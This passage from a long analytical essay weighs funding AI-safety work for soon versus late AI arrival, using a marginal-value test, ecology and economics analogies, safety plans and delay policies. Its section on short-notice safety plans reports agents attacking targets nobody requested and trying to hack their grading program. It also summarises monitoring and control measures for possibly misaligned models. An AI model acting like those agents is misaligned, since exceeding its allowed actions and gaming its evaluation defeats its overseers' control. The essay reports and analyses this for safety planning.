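She can estimate leverage separately for the two kinds of research. Suppose half of the human work in the earlier example goes to problems with reliable tests and half to problems without them, and the 900 researcher-years of AI work help only with the first half. For problems with reliable tests, the totals become 950 researcher-years in the soon scenario and 1,400 in the late one, which is only about 1.5 times as much. For the rest, the totals are still 50 and 500, a ratio of ten, so soon work keeps all the leverage it had from being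 neglected.

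## Testing whether separate efforts beat a single strategy

A funder who knows the value of work on risks that may arrive soon and of work on risks that may arrive late must still decide whether to fund the two separately or look for work that helps in either case. The test below is reconstructed from Cotton-Barratt's idea of marginal value and does not appear in his report.

### The basic test

General work is meant to help whenever the risk arrives. One unit of it does as much good as *a* units of work specialised for soon risks if the risk comes soon, and as much as *b* units of work specialised for late risks if it comes late. For example, if a $1 million general project does as much good as $800,000 of soon work in the soon scenario and $500,000 of late work in the late scenario, then *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5. We assume for now that specialised work is useless in the other scenario.

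The funder could instead split the same money between specialists. If she puts a share t into soon work and the rest into late work, she gets t units in the soon scenario and 1 − t in the late one. Two lines of algebra then compare the split with general work:

- If a + b ≤ 1, set t = a. The split delivers a in the soon scenario and 1 − a in the late one, and 1 − a is at least b.
- If a + b > 1, set t = a/(a + b). The split delivers a/(a + b) and b/(a + b), which are smaller than a and b.

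If a + b is at most 1, some mix of specialists does at least as well as general work in both scenarios, so the funder can ignore general work. If a + b is more than 1, general work does better than some mix of specialists in both scenarios. In the example, a + b is 1.3. General work delivers 0.8 in the soon scenario and 0.5 in the late one, while a mix of 62% soon specialists and 38% late specialists delivers 0.62 and 0.38.

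On a graph with soon results along the bottom and late results up the side, all the splits lie on a straight line from one unit of soon work to one unit of late work. If a + b is above 1, general work lies beyond that line, and the frontier (the edge of what the money can achieve) bends outward to reach it. If a + b is 1 or less, the frontier is the straight line.

Neither result depends on the probabilities of the scenarios or on how fast returns diminish. The funder only has to estimate a and b, which she can do by asking specialists in each scenario how much spending on their own kind of work would be as valuable as $1 million of general work. If both answer $600,000, general work passes the test even though each of them thinks it wastes 40% of the money.

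When a + b is above 1, she also has no reason to pay for both kinds of specialised work. She can take money from the two in the proportion a to b, spend it on general work, and do better in both scenarios. She can repeat this until one kind has no money left.

Suppose the funder in the first example has $10 million and faces logarithmic returns, so her best split between specialists is $3 million for soon work and $7 million for late work. If a and b are both 0.6, she should put $7.5 million into general work and $2.5 million into late work. That gives her the equivalent of $4.5 million of soon work and $7 million of late work, so she gains in the soon scenario and loses nothing in the late one. If a and b are both 0.7, she should put everything into general work.

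In practice she will run out of good general projects. If she funds the best ones first, a + b falls as she goes, and once it reaches 1 she should spend the rest on specialists. This is one way a sensible portfolio can contain all three kinds of work.

### Losing work and losing results

In the earlier example with ten grants, an all-purpose project with 70% of the effect of specialised work added less than the portfolio, although 0.7 + 0.7 is well above 1. This is because the example subtracted 30% from the result, which fell from 2.93 points to 2.05. If the 30% is instead subtracted from the amount of work, ten all-purpose grants are equivalent to seven specialised ones and add 2.59 points, more than the portfolio's 2.37.

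The right calculation depends on why general work is worse. A researcher who doesn't know when AI will arrive may spend 30% of her time on questions that turn out not to matter, and more money makes up for that lost work. But if part of the problem is impossible to solve without knowing how the AI system is built, more money for general work won't help with that part.

The test works in both cases if the funder measures a and b for the whole amount she plans to spend. Ten all-purpose grants add 2.05 points, slightly less than the 2.08 that four specialised grants add, so a and b are each just under 0.4. Their sum is below 0.8, and general work fails the test. If she measured a and b on a single small grant, the result would be much more favourable to general work.

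### When one scenario deserves more weight

General work that beats some mix of specialists may still lose to the particular mix, or the single kind of specialised work, that the funder would otherwise choose. To check, she needs v(S) and v(L), the values of one more unit of specialised soon work and late work in Cotton-Barratt's models. A unit of general work is worth

a × v(S) + b × v(L)

and it is the best buy if this is more than the larger of v(S) and v(L). That happens when

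(1 − a)/b < v(L)/v(S) < a/(1 − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, general work is the best option when a unit of late work is worth between 0.4 and 1.6 times as much as a unit of soon work. Such a range exists only if a + b is above 1, and it widens as the sum rises.

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 medians are too old to act on, but they show how the choice can depend on the model. The ratio v(L)/v(S) is about 0.30 under his direct model and about 1.5 under his growth model.

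| a | b | General work wins if v(L)/v(S) is between | Best buy at 0.30 | Best buy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 and 9 | General | General |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.25 and 1.19 | General | Late |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 and 1.6 | Soon | General |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 and 1.5 | Soon | Late, by a very small margin |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No range | Soon | Late |

The weights matter much less for a community that already funds both kinds of specialised work and has divided its money as well as it can. An extra dollar must be worth the same in either kind, or the community could do better by moving money between them. When v(S) equals v(L), general work is the best buy exactly when a + b is above 1. This condition doesn't include the forecasts because the community has already used them to divide its money.

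Few people believe the present division is that good. A funder who shares Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that the soon scenario is neglected should give v(S) more weight. Specialised work on the soon scenario may then beat even a general project whose a + b is well above 1.

Disagreement about the weights tends to favour general work. Suppose one adviser says that a unit of soon work is worth 10 and a unit of late work is worth 1, and another says the reverse. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, general work is worth 8.5 according to the first adviser and 5.8 according to the second, so each would instead recommend the kind of specialised work they value at 10. But if the funder trusts them equally, each kind of specialised work is worth 5.5 on average and general work is worth 7.15, so she should fund general work even though neither adviser recommends it.

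### Specialised work that helps in both scenarios

If Greenblatt is right that work aimed at early AI arrival stays useful even if AI arrives late, general work has to achieve more to be worth funding, because specialists already provide some of the same benefits.

Transfer is the share of its usefulness that specialised work keeps in the other scenario. If both kinds have the same transfer, general work beats some mix of specialists in both scenarios only if

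a + b > 1 + transfer

With a transfer of 30%, the project with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 only breaks even. It loses if soon work keeps half its usefulness in the late scenario and late work keeps none in the soon one. The funder can then spend $800,000 on soon work and $200,000 on late work, which gives her 0.8 in the soon scenario and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 in the late one.

A single project intended to help whether risks arrive soon or late has to help more than a mix of specialised projects would. Pointing out that it helps in both scenarios is not enough to justify it, because the mix does that too.

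### Set-up costs

A new effort costs money before it helps anyone, because somebody has to hire staff, learn the subject and build relationships. Running two separate efforts means paying these costs twice.

Suppose the budget is 10 and each effort costs 1 to set up. Two specialised efforts leave 8 for the work itself, so an even split delivers 4 in each scenario. One general effort leaves 9. If a and b are both 0.45, it delivers 4.05 in each scenario and beats the even split, even though a + b is only 0.9. The break-even value of a + b is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a budget of 100 it would be about 0.99, so set-up costs matter mainly to small funders.

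The advantage is also smaller for a funder who wouldn't want an even split. With a 30% chance of the soon scenario and logarithmic returns, the funder would spend 2.4 on soon work and 5.6 on late work. For general work to match the specialists, a and b would then each have to be about 0.48.

Set-up costs can also count against general work. If the general effort needs experts in both scenarios and costs 2 to set up, it has 8 left and delivers only 3.6 in each. If specialised organisations already exist, they have paid their set-up costs and can deliver 5 in each scenario. A new general organisation would have only 9 to spend, so a + b would have to exceed 1.11 for it to do better.

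### Generalists and specialists in ecology

In 1962, the ecologist Richard Levins asked a similar question about when a species in a varying environment does best as a single generalist type and when it does best as a mixture of specialists. He plotted each type of organism as a point whose coordinates were its fitness in each environment, where fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring.

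According to *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008), a mixed population's fitness in each environment is the average of its members' fitness there. If each type is plotted as a point by its fitness in each environment, a mixture of two types therefore lies on the straight line between their points. All possible mixtures together form the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. The a + b test is a small case of this, with two specialists and one generalist.

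Whether a generalist can beat a mixture of specialists depends on the shape of the curve that joins the specialists through all the intermediate types. If the curve bulges outward, as it tends to when the two environments are similar, an intermediate type does fairly well in both, and a generalist can beat a mixture. If it sags inward, as it tends to when the environments are very different, intermediate types do too poorly in each to beat a mixture.

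The same should be true of arrival dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that work keeps 90% of its usefulness if AI arrives five years before or after the date the work was designed for, 30% if the gap is ten years, and none if it is twenty. If AI will come in either five or fifteen years, work designed for year ten has a = b = 0.9. The sum of 1.8 exceeds the threshold of 1.3, which allows for 30% transfer, so a single strategy is better. If AI will come in either five or twenty-five years, work designed for year fifteen has a = b = 0.3, and separate efforts are better.

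Ecology also leads to the same division as the funder's $3 million and $7 million, for a different reason. Suppose an annual plant grows where 30% of years are wet. Its wet-type seeds leave ten offspring each in a wet year and none in a dry one, and its dry-type seeds do the reverse. If it made only dry-type seeds, its line would die out in the first wet year. Its descendants multiply fastest in the long run, by about 5.4 times a year on average, if 30% of its seeds are wet-type and 70% are dry-type. A generalist with six offspring every year would outgrow this mix.

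The mixture is best for the plant even without diminishing returns, because growth multiplies from year to year and one year without offspring wipes out all earlier gains. The funder gets the same proportions only because she assumes logarithmic returns. Without diminishing returns, she should no longer split her money, because humanity will face the arrival of transformative AI only once and she has no equivalent of the plant's long run of wet and dry years to average over.

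Levins later described his general approach in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He favoured models that depend on whether a curve rises or falls and bulges or sags, and that predict inequalities instead of exact quantities. That approach also suits the choice between general and specialised work, because nobody can estimate a to two decimal places, but people may be able to tell whether a + b is nearer to 0.6 or 1.6.

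### Flexible and specialised factories

Economists have studied this problem as a choice between factories. In *Production and Distribution in the Short Run* (1939), George Stigler argued that a factory built for one level of output will produce that amount more cheaply than a flexible one designed to work tolerably well over a wide range.

Suppose a specialised factory costs $10,000 a week to run when demand is normal and $16,000 when it is unusually high or low, while a flexible factory costs $11,500 in any week. The flexible factory is cheaper on average if demand is abnormal in more than a quarter of weeks. It still costs more than the specialised factory in every week of normal demand. Similarly, if AI comes soon, general work with a = 0.8 will not have been the best choice.

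A firm can also become more flexible by using more labour and less machinery, since laying off workers is easier than selling a machine. That suggests looking for general work among things people can redirect later.

But the firm has much better information than the funder. It sees demand every week, can count how often demand was abnormal, and can compare its costs with its competitors'. It can also survive a bad week. The funder has no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate the odds, and may find out that it chose wrongly only when it is too late to choose again.

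### Parallel research projects

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that the case for a military research programme developing several designs at once is strongest when the air force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's 1961 example of developing a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes and at least one is good, it can finish that one.

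| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the best number to build at once is three.

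Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. That plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. Building two prototypes at once is better if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million.

The aircraft example supports separate soon and late efforts less than it may seem to. All the prototypes are attempts at the same aircraft, and after 20 months the air force knows which is best and stops paying for the others. Soon and late efforts address different scenarios, and a funder can't run a cheap trial to find out which one will happen. The example also has no equivalent of general work. Nelson's argument applies more directly within a scenario, where several research groups can try different solutions to the same problem.

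The American atomic bomb programme shows both uses of the idea. According to Scherer, the government at first backed five methods of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and kept four of them going into production. The ranking of the methods in official estimates changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the favourites in late 1941, but it proved too difficult, and the government cancelled the plant in November 1942. Although it was a bad bet for a wartime deadline, the centrifuge became the preferred method of poorer countries decades later.

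Scherer also looked at plans that start with a few projects and add more if none succeeds. When each project had a 5% chance of success and the aim was a 95% chance overall, the cheapest plan ran 6 projects in the first period, followed by 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. That plan needs all six periods to reach 95%. If the deadline came after three, the chance of success would be only 66%, compared with 79% if the same 60 projects had been spread evenly, ten to a period. An uncertain deadline is therefore a reason to start more projects early than the cheapest plan does.

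Nelson's point about cheap prototypes helps in estimating a and b. Suppose a funder with $10 million gives the two scenarios equal weight and thinks a and b are equally likely to be both 0.8 or both 0.3. Without more information, she might split her money between specialists and get $5 million of useful work in either scenario. If she first spends $500,000 on a pilot that reveals the true values, she has a 50% chance of getting $7.6 million of useful work from general projects, and otherwise gets $4.75 million from specialists. The pilot is well worth its cost unless it takes so long that AI arrives first.

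### Strategies that work in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, looked for single policies that do reasonably well in a wide range of futures. They wanted a method for cases where experts cannot agree on probabilities or even on what counts as a good outcome.

They measured policies by their regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done there. They call a policy robust if its regret is small across many futures and by many people's values. Their example was a computer simulation of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century.

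The analysis began with sixteen fixed policies. Each would speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year, with the amount set separately for rich and poor countries. A mild policy of one extra point everywhere failed badly in futures where the economy grew much faster than technology cut pollution per unit of output. A crash programme did well in those futures but imposed needless costs in others. All sixteen policies failed badly in many futures by at least one of four measures of human welfare, and a fixed compromise was no more robust than the extremes.

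Policies that adjusted did better. Lempert and colleagues tested a target of no increase in pollution per unit of output, with governments changing their measures each year to meet it. This policy failed when cleaner technology was extremely expensive in poor countries, because governments kept to the target while their economies collapsed. The researchers then let governments relax the target if meeting it would cost more than 1% of national income in a year. This "Safety Valve" policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures.

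They calculated how probable those 51 futures would have to be to change the decision, rather than guessing their probability. A different policy would become the better choice only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as any future outside that group, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. They also asked RAND colleagues to invent surprises, such as an epidemic that doubles death rates for twenty years. These cast little doubt on the policy.

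The funder would be wrong to choose a policy to keep the largest regret small, for the same reason that it was wrong to choose the five-and-five division. But at this last step Lempert and colleagues compare average regret, weighted by the odds of each future. The policy with the lowest average regret always has the highest expected value, because the best achievable result in each future doesn't depend on which policy is being compared with it.

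A funder can use the same method on general work. Suppose a project has a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, but b falls to zero if relations between the great powers break down before AI arrives in the late scenario. If soon and late work have equal marginal value, the project is still the best use of her money unless the chance of that breakdown in the late scenario is above 60%. She may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 60% than to estimate it.

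The RAND study compares only single policies, so it doesn't show that a single strategy beats separate efforts. It does suggest that the best general strategy may change over time. The hundred researchers in the earlier example followed such a strategy. They worked on the soon scenario for five years and then switched to the late one, which gave each scenario 500 researcher-years. Specialists would have done 500 by the early date or 1,000 by the later one, so a is 1 and b is 0.5. If the researchers need a year to retrain when they switch, b falls to 0.4, and the strategy still passes the test easily.

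Switching works in this example because the researchers can see that the early date has passed. Similarly, governments in the RAND model can measure their costs every year and have decades to correct mistakes. A strategy that depends on a warning loses this advantage if the warning comes too late to act on. In that case, its values of a and b are only those of the work people had already done.

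## Strategies meant to serve soon and late scenarios alike

A single strategy must keep enough of its usefulness in both scenarios to pass the a + b test. The best candidates are research that addresses soon scenarios while also training people, safety plans usable at short notice, research agendas that AI could finish, and efforts to delay AI.

### Soon work that also builds a field

Greenblatt expects work aimed at AI arriving soon to stay useful if AI arrives late, and he thinks work aimed at a late arrival usually transfers less well to the soon scenario. If he is right, a funder may not need to look for work designed for both scenarios, because work aimed at the soon scenario already serves both.

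Suppose soon work keeps half of its usefulness in the late scenario, while late work has none in the soon scenario. A unit of soon work is then worth v(S) + 0.5 × v(L) and a unit of late work is worth v(L), so late work is better only if v(L) is more than twice v(S). If soon work were useless in the late scenario, late work would be better whenever v(L) exceeded v(S).

Forethought suggests that direct work on the soon scenario also helps if AI takes longer, because it builds a research community whose members can move to other problems. The findings go out of date, so most of the benefit to the late scenario has to come from people.

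A funder can estimate the value that a project aimed at soon risks would have in the late scenario by comparing it with late-risk work that has the same kind of benefit. Suppose $1 million spent on a training programme produces ten capable researchers, while $1 million spent on a research project aimed at soon risks trains four people on the job. If all four stay in the field, the project has 40% of the programme's value in the late scenario, plus whatever its findings are still worth. If two of them leave to make AI more capable, the 40% falls to 20%, and those two may do harm.

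Neither Greenblatt nor Forethought gives any data on this. Greenblatt says he is judging by how transfer looks in practice, but his reply gives no examples. A funder could check part of the claim fairly cheaply by finding out what people who worked five or ten years ago on projects aimed at risks that might arrive soon are doing now.

Forethought agrees with Greenblatt only in part, because some work aimed at late scenarios loses value if people put it off. One example is outreach to school and university students. A student recruited in 2026 could be an experienced researcher by 2035, but one recruited in 2031 would have had only four years to learn.

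Work aimed at soon scenarios is also less useful in late ones when it depends on who is powerful now. Forethought thinks investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if AI comes soon, because over a longer period their share prices may crash or competitors may overtake them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord worries about people in AI safety who sacrifice their principles to appeal to whichever companies are in the lead. The compromise will have achieved nothing if those companies later fall behind.

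### When soon work does harm if AI comes late

The commenter who cited Anthropic against Greenblatt was describing negative transfer. If people build advanced AI faster because they believe it will arrive early, their work makes the late scenario worse or prevents it. Another reader answered that AI companies exist to build AI and would do so whatever their justification. The first commenter replied that this doesn't excuse people who fund or support the companies in the hope of reducing risk.

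Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that Anthropic can improve safety practices across the industry by setting an example, and that this works better if the company is ahead, but he grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example pushes competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the trade is bad for the world.

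Amodei's stated reasons don't depend mainly on powerful AI arriving soon. He argues that many others can build it, and that authoritarian states must not do so first. Those reasons are more pressing if powerful AI is close, because there is less time to try anything else.

The objection is therefore strong against building advanced AI to influence how others build it, and against funding companies that do so. It is much weaker against testing models or writing emergency plans, which probably do little to speed up AI. A funder should estimate transfer for each project and allow for negative values. Suppose a unit of soon work does enough harm in the late scenario to cancel the good done by 0.3 units of late work. If v(S) and v(L) are equal, that unit of soon work is worth 0.7 units overall. A funder who assumed that it kept half its usefulness in the late scenario would value it at 1.5 units,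 more than twice as much.

### Safety plans for use at short notice

Google DeepMind wants a safety plan that it could quickly put into practice whenever AI becomes dangerous. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "anytime" approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can add to how they already train and run AI.

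The plan has two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. The developer first tries to train a model that does what its makers intend. People can't always judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so two copies of the model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, whose verdicts the developer uses in training. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model like an employee who might betray it. It limits what the model can access and checks its output with a monitoring system that uses little compute. A second system that uses more compute examines anything suspicious.

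DeepMind's plan should be useful if AI comes soon, since Shah and colleagues designed it for that case. But they describe it as a research agenda with many open problems, so "ready" means only that developers could apply whatever exists at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including his own. These incidents don't test DeepMind's plan directly, but they suggest some caution because they show that leading companies could not yet reliably control their agents with the methods they had.

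In the late scenario, the plan's value depends on whether developers still build AI roughly as they do now. Shah and colleagues expect them to for the foreseeable future, because current methods have a strong record, an enormous lead in money and trained staff, and no mature competitor. Their evidence for continued progress covers only the years to 2030. If progress stalls, they expect the plan to matter less because dangerous AI won't arrive. If a new kind of AI replaces the current one, they say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate.

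A funder thinking about 2045 faces the possibility that present methods stall around 2030 and a different kind of AI becomes dangerous fifteen years later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI in the late scenario resembles today's, and that the plan is 80% as useful as specialised late work if it does and 10% as useful if it doesn't. Then b is 0.45. If a is 0.9, a + b is 1.35, which passes the basic test, but only narrowly if specialised work has a transfer of 30%.

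Developers can make the plan last longer by revising it. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow gradually. A developer can then prepare for what the next few advances may bring and leave more distant dangers, such as superintelligence, until there is more evidence about them. But if a plan takes one unit of work to prepare and a fifth of it goes out of date each year, keeping it ready for fifteen years takes another three units. A funder who felt sure that AI was twenty years away would therefore do better to wait.

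Readiness also has a drawback, because it favours research that can be done quickly. Shah and colleagues mostly leave out methods that might offer stronger guarantees but may not be finished in time. They still recommend investing in some of them, such as mathematical proofs about AI systems and a better scientific understanding of how those systems learn. They consider their approach suitable as an AI company's main plan, which does not mean it is all a funder needs to support.

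### Research agendas left for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research needing thirty years can still be valuable if AI arrives in three. Once AI can do research, people can direct it to continue an unfinished agenda. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on.

Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. People may need decades to make it practical, but the better they understand its questions by the time AI arrives, the better they can direct AIs to answer them. Work aimed at late risks would then also help somewhat in the soon scenario, though Greenblatt thinks such work mostly doesn't.

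Much of the discussion under the essay was about whether anyone would assign AI to such agendas. One commenter expects AI companies' leaders to decide, so an agenda they don't respect would probably get no AI labor. In that case, researchers should try to make their agendas credible now and learn what they need to supervise AIs doing research, but leave heavy programming until AI makes it take little effort.

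Another commenter answered that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research, and could continue to if even one leading company kept selling access. Others doubted that any would, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or sell access only to large, vetted customers. If AI were improving fast enough, a model ninety days behind the best could be far weaker.

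The most sceptical commenter guessed that early arrival makes long-term research about ten times less useful. Work on theory takes time away from policy and from monitoring present systems, and a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. The commenter also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Someone else objected that the AI receiving the agenda may be untrustworthy.

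A tenfold loss is easy to reach. Suppose there is a 50% chance that trustworthy AI researchers exist before the danger arrives, a 40% chance that someone then assigns them to the agenda, and a 50% chance that the human head start then makes a difference. The chance of all three is 10%. If soon work keeps half its usefulness in the late scenario and late work keeps 10% of its usefulness in the soon scenario, late work is the better choice once v(L) exceeds 1.8 times v(S). The threshold would be twice v(S) if late work kept none. So Nesov's argument is a reason to value unfinished work a little more, but it seldom changes which work to fund.

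In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. This counts against Nesov's argument when a test can measure success. But he is mostly concerned with problems that have no such test, where people could help more by working out what a good answer would look like and how to check it.

Some work also takes years however capable the researcher is. One commenter compared the situation to research on ageing, where AI may eventually do the analysis but somebody has to follow the same people for decades to collect the data. A funder who accepts Nesov's argument should look for similar work in AI safety, such as keeping long records of how AI systems and their users behave.

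### Delaying the risk

A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* wanted more work on delaying AI. They had seen almost no research reports that asked how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. They thought pausing AI was the best answer in that case, but were less sure it was best overall, because some research might be more valuable if AI was going to come late anyway.

Delay makes the soon scenario less likely, while research makes people better prepared for it. Suppose the soon scenario has a 30% probability and humanity survives it 60% of the time, while the late scenario has a 70% probability and humanity survives it 80% of the time. The overall chance of survival is then 74%. If a policy moves ten points of probability from the soon scenario to the late one, that chance rises to 76%. To gain the same two points, research on the soon scenario would have to raise survival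 in it from 60% to almost 67%.

This calculation treats all late arrivals as equally safe, so it exaggerates the value of delaying AI until just past the cut-off. A three-month delay gives people only three more months to prepare. A better assumption is that the twenty-point difference builds up evenly over ten years, so each year of delay adds two points.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, calls for a longer delay than that. Amodei believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use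 the time, including more testing and better methods for understanding what happens inside models.

He does not want to halt development. He would start with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then ask companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

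In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much such measures would delay AI. His estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them for as long as rapid progress lasts.

| Measure | Delay | Gain at two points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 to 0.02 of a point |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 0.15 of a point |
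| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.8 of a point |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 points |

The two middle rows show delays to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The waiting periods would delay full automation of AI research by less, about two weeks and two months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the training run is slightly too low.

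Anthropic's own measures so far would therefore gain much less time than Amodei said was needed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he wants the car to stop. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he thought 85 was more accurate.

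Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much each year of slowdown is worth. Amodei expects large gains from the next year or two. Lifland does not think people are close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, so he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a short delay may add less than two points a year, and most of the benefit would come from a long one. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

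Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. After a pause, development resumes automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling reason to end it. He hasn't settled what a moratorium should forbid, but suggests a ceiling on AI's abilities, a limit on how much they grow each year, or a limit on the computing power used for automated AI research.

### What could go wrong with delay

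Governments may refuse a slowdown. According to The Indian Express, Amodei's condition for one is that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

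Ord thinks people give up on an agreement too quickly. If AI improves gradually, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems and will want to protect themselves. That is more likely to help if AI comes late, because in the soon scenario there may be no time to negotiate, and the measures that companies can adopt immediately delay AI by weeks or months. A funder should therefore multiply the value of a delay by the chance of getting it. If a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a five-year delay, and each year of delay adds two points, the campaign is worth half a point.

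A moratorium could also backfire. Ord mentions a political backlash, a growing stock of computing power, and many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers would have eight times as many at the end of a three-year ban. He suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a long moratorium could become normal, discourage speculative investment, and get easier to maintain.

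The growing stock of chips is one reason the 80% survival figure may be too high for a delay forced by a ban. Forethought expects slower progress after a late arrival partly because whatever makes AI hard to build would also make it hard to improve, but a ban does not make the research harder. If survival after a forced delay is only 70%, moving ten percentage points of probability from early to late arrival adds one point to overall survival instead of two.

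Delaying advanced AI also leaves more years in which something else could destroy civilisation. Forethought worries about AI-assisted biological weapons and war between great powers in the years before superintelligence. If a year of delay raises survival from 74% to 76%, the risk from these other dangers would have to exceed about 2.6% a year to outweigh the gain. Taylor and MacAskill's guesses for 2027, 2035 and 2045 imply that each extra year adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of catastrophic risk. At 0.2 points, a year of delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving AI by more than about 0.15 points. On those guesses, exposure to other risks is a much weaker objection to delay than doubts about whether delay is feasible.

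### Work that still needs separate efforts

Some work for late scenarios has to start long before anyone knows that AI will arrive late. Ord gives the example of verifying a treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks ideas like this come only after people have worked on a problem for a long time, and that political opinion had to shift before governments would accept this one. With AI, both countries might destroy equal numbers of chips.

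Senior careers in government, new academic fields and alternatives to current alignment methods also take years to develop. Institutions for a world with little work left for people would too, and Ord includes them among the projects worth starting. A research group that works on today's models may train some of the people these projects need, but it won't give them ten years of experience in a ministry.

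In the soon scenario, Forethought particularly values detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already work. Such a plan has to specify which company does what to which model, and which officials can authorise it. If the plan left out those details so that it also suited 2040, nobody could carry it out quickly.

In Ord's example of the town near the volcano, the evacuation plan comes closest to serving both scenarios. It would also save lives in an eruption ten years from now if someone keeps it up to date, but lava would still bury the town. The earthworks could save the town, but only if people finish them before the eruption.

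## Setting the shares for a community and for one person

Many projects help mainly if risks arrive soon or mainly if they arrive late, so a funder still has to decide how to split her money between the two kinds. The best split depends on the size of her budget as well as on her forecasts.

### From marginal values to shares

Suppose the soon scenario has a probability of 0.2 and the late one 0.8. Other people will do 100 units of work on the soon scenario before its deadline and 1,000 on the late one. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more unit is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by all the work on it. If the funder has already added s units of soon work and l units of late work, the next unit of each is worth

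soon: 0.2 / (100 + s)

late: 0.8 / (1,000 + l)

Before she spends anything, these values are 0.0020 for soon work and 0.0008 for late work, so her first unit should go to soon work. Each unit she adds there makes the next one less valuable, until its value falls to 0.0008 when 100 + s = 250, or s = 150. If her budget is 150 or less, she should spend all of it on soon work, even though she thinks AI will probably come late.

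If she has more than 150 units, she should keep the two values equal. The values 0.2/(100 + s) and 0.8/(1,000 + l) are equal when total late work is four times total soon work. With her budget of 500, everyone's work adds up to 1,600 units. A fifth of that, 320 units, should be soon work. Other people supply 100 of those, so she supplies 220. The remaining 1,280 units should be late work. Others supply 1,000 of those, so she supplies 280.

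| Her budget | Soon work | Late work | Soon share of her budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 220 | 280 | 44% |
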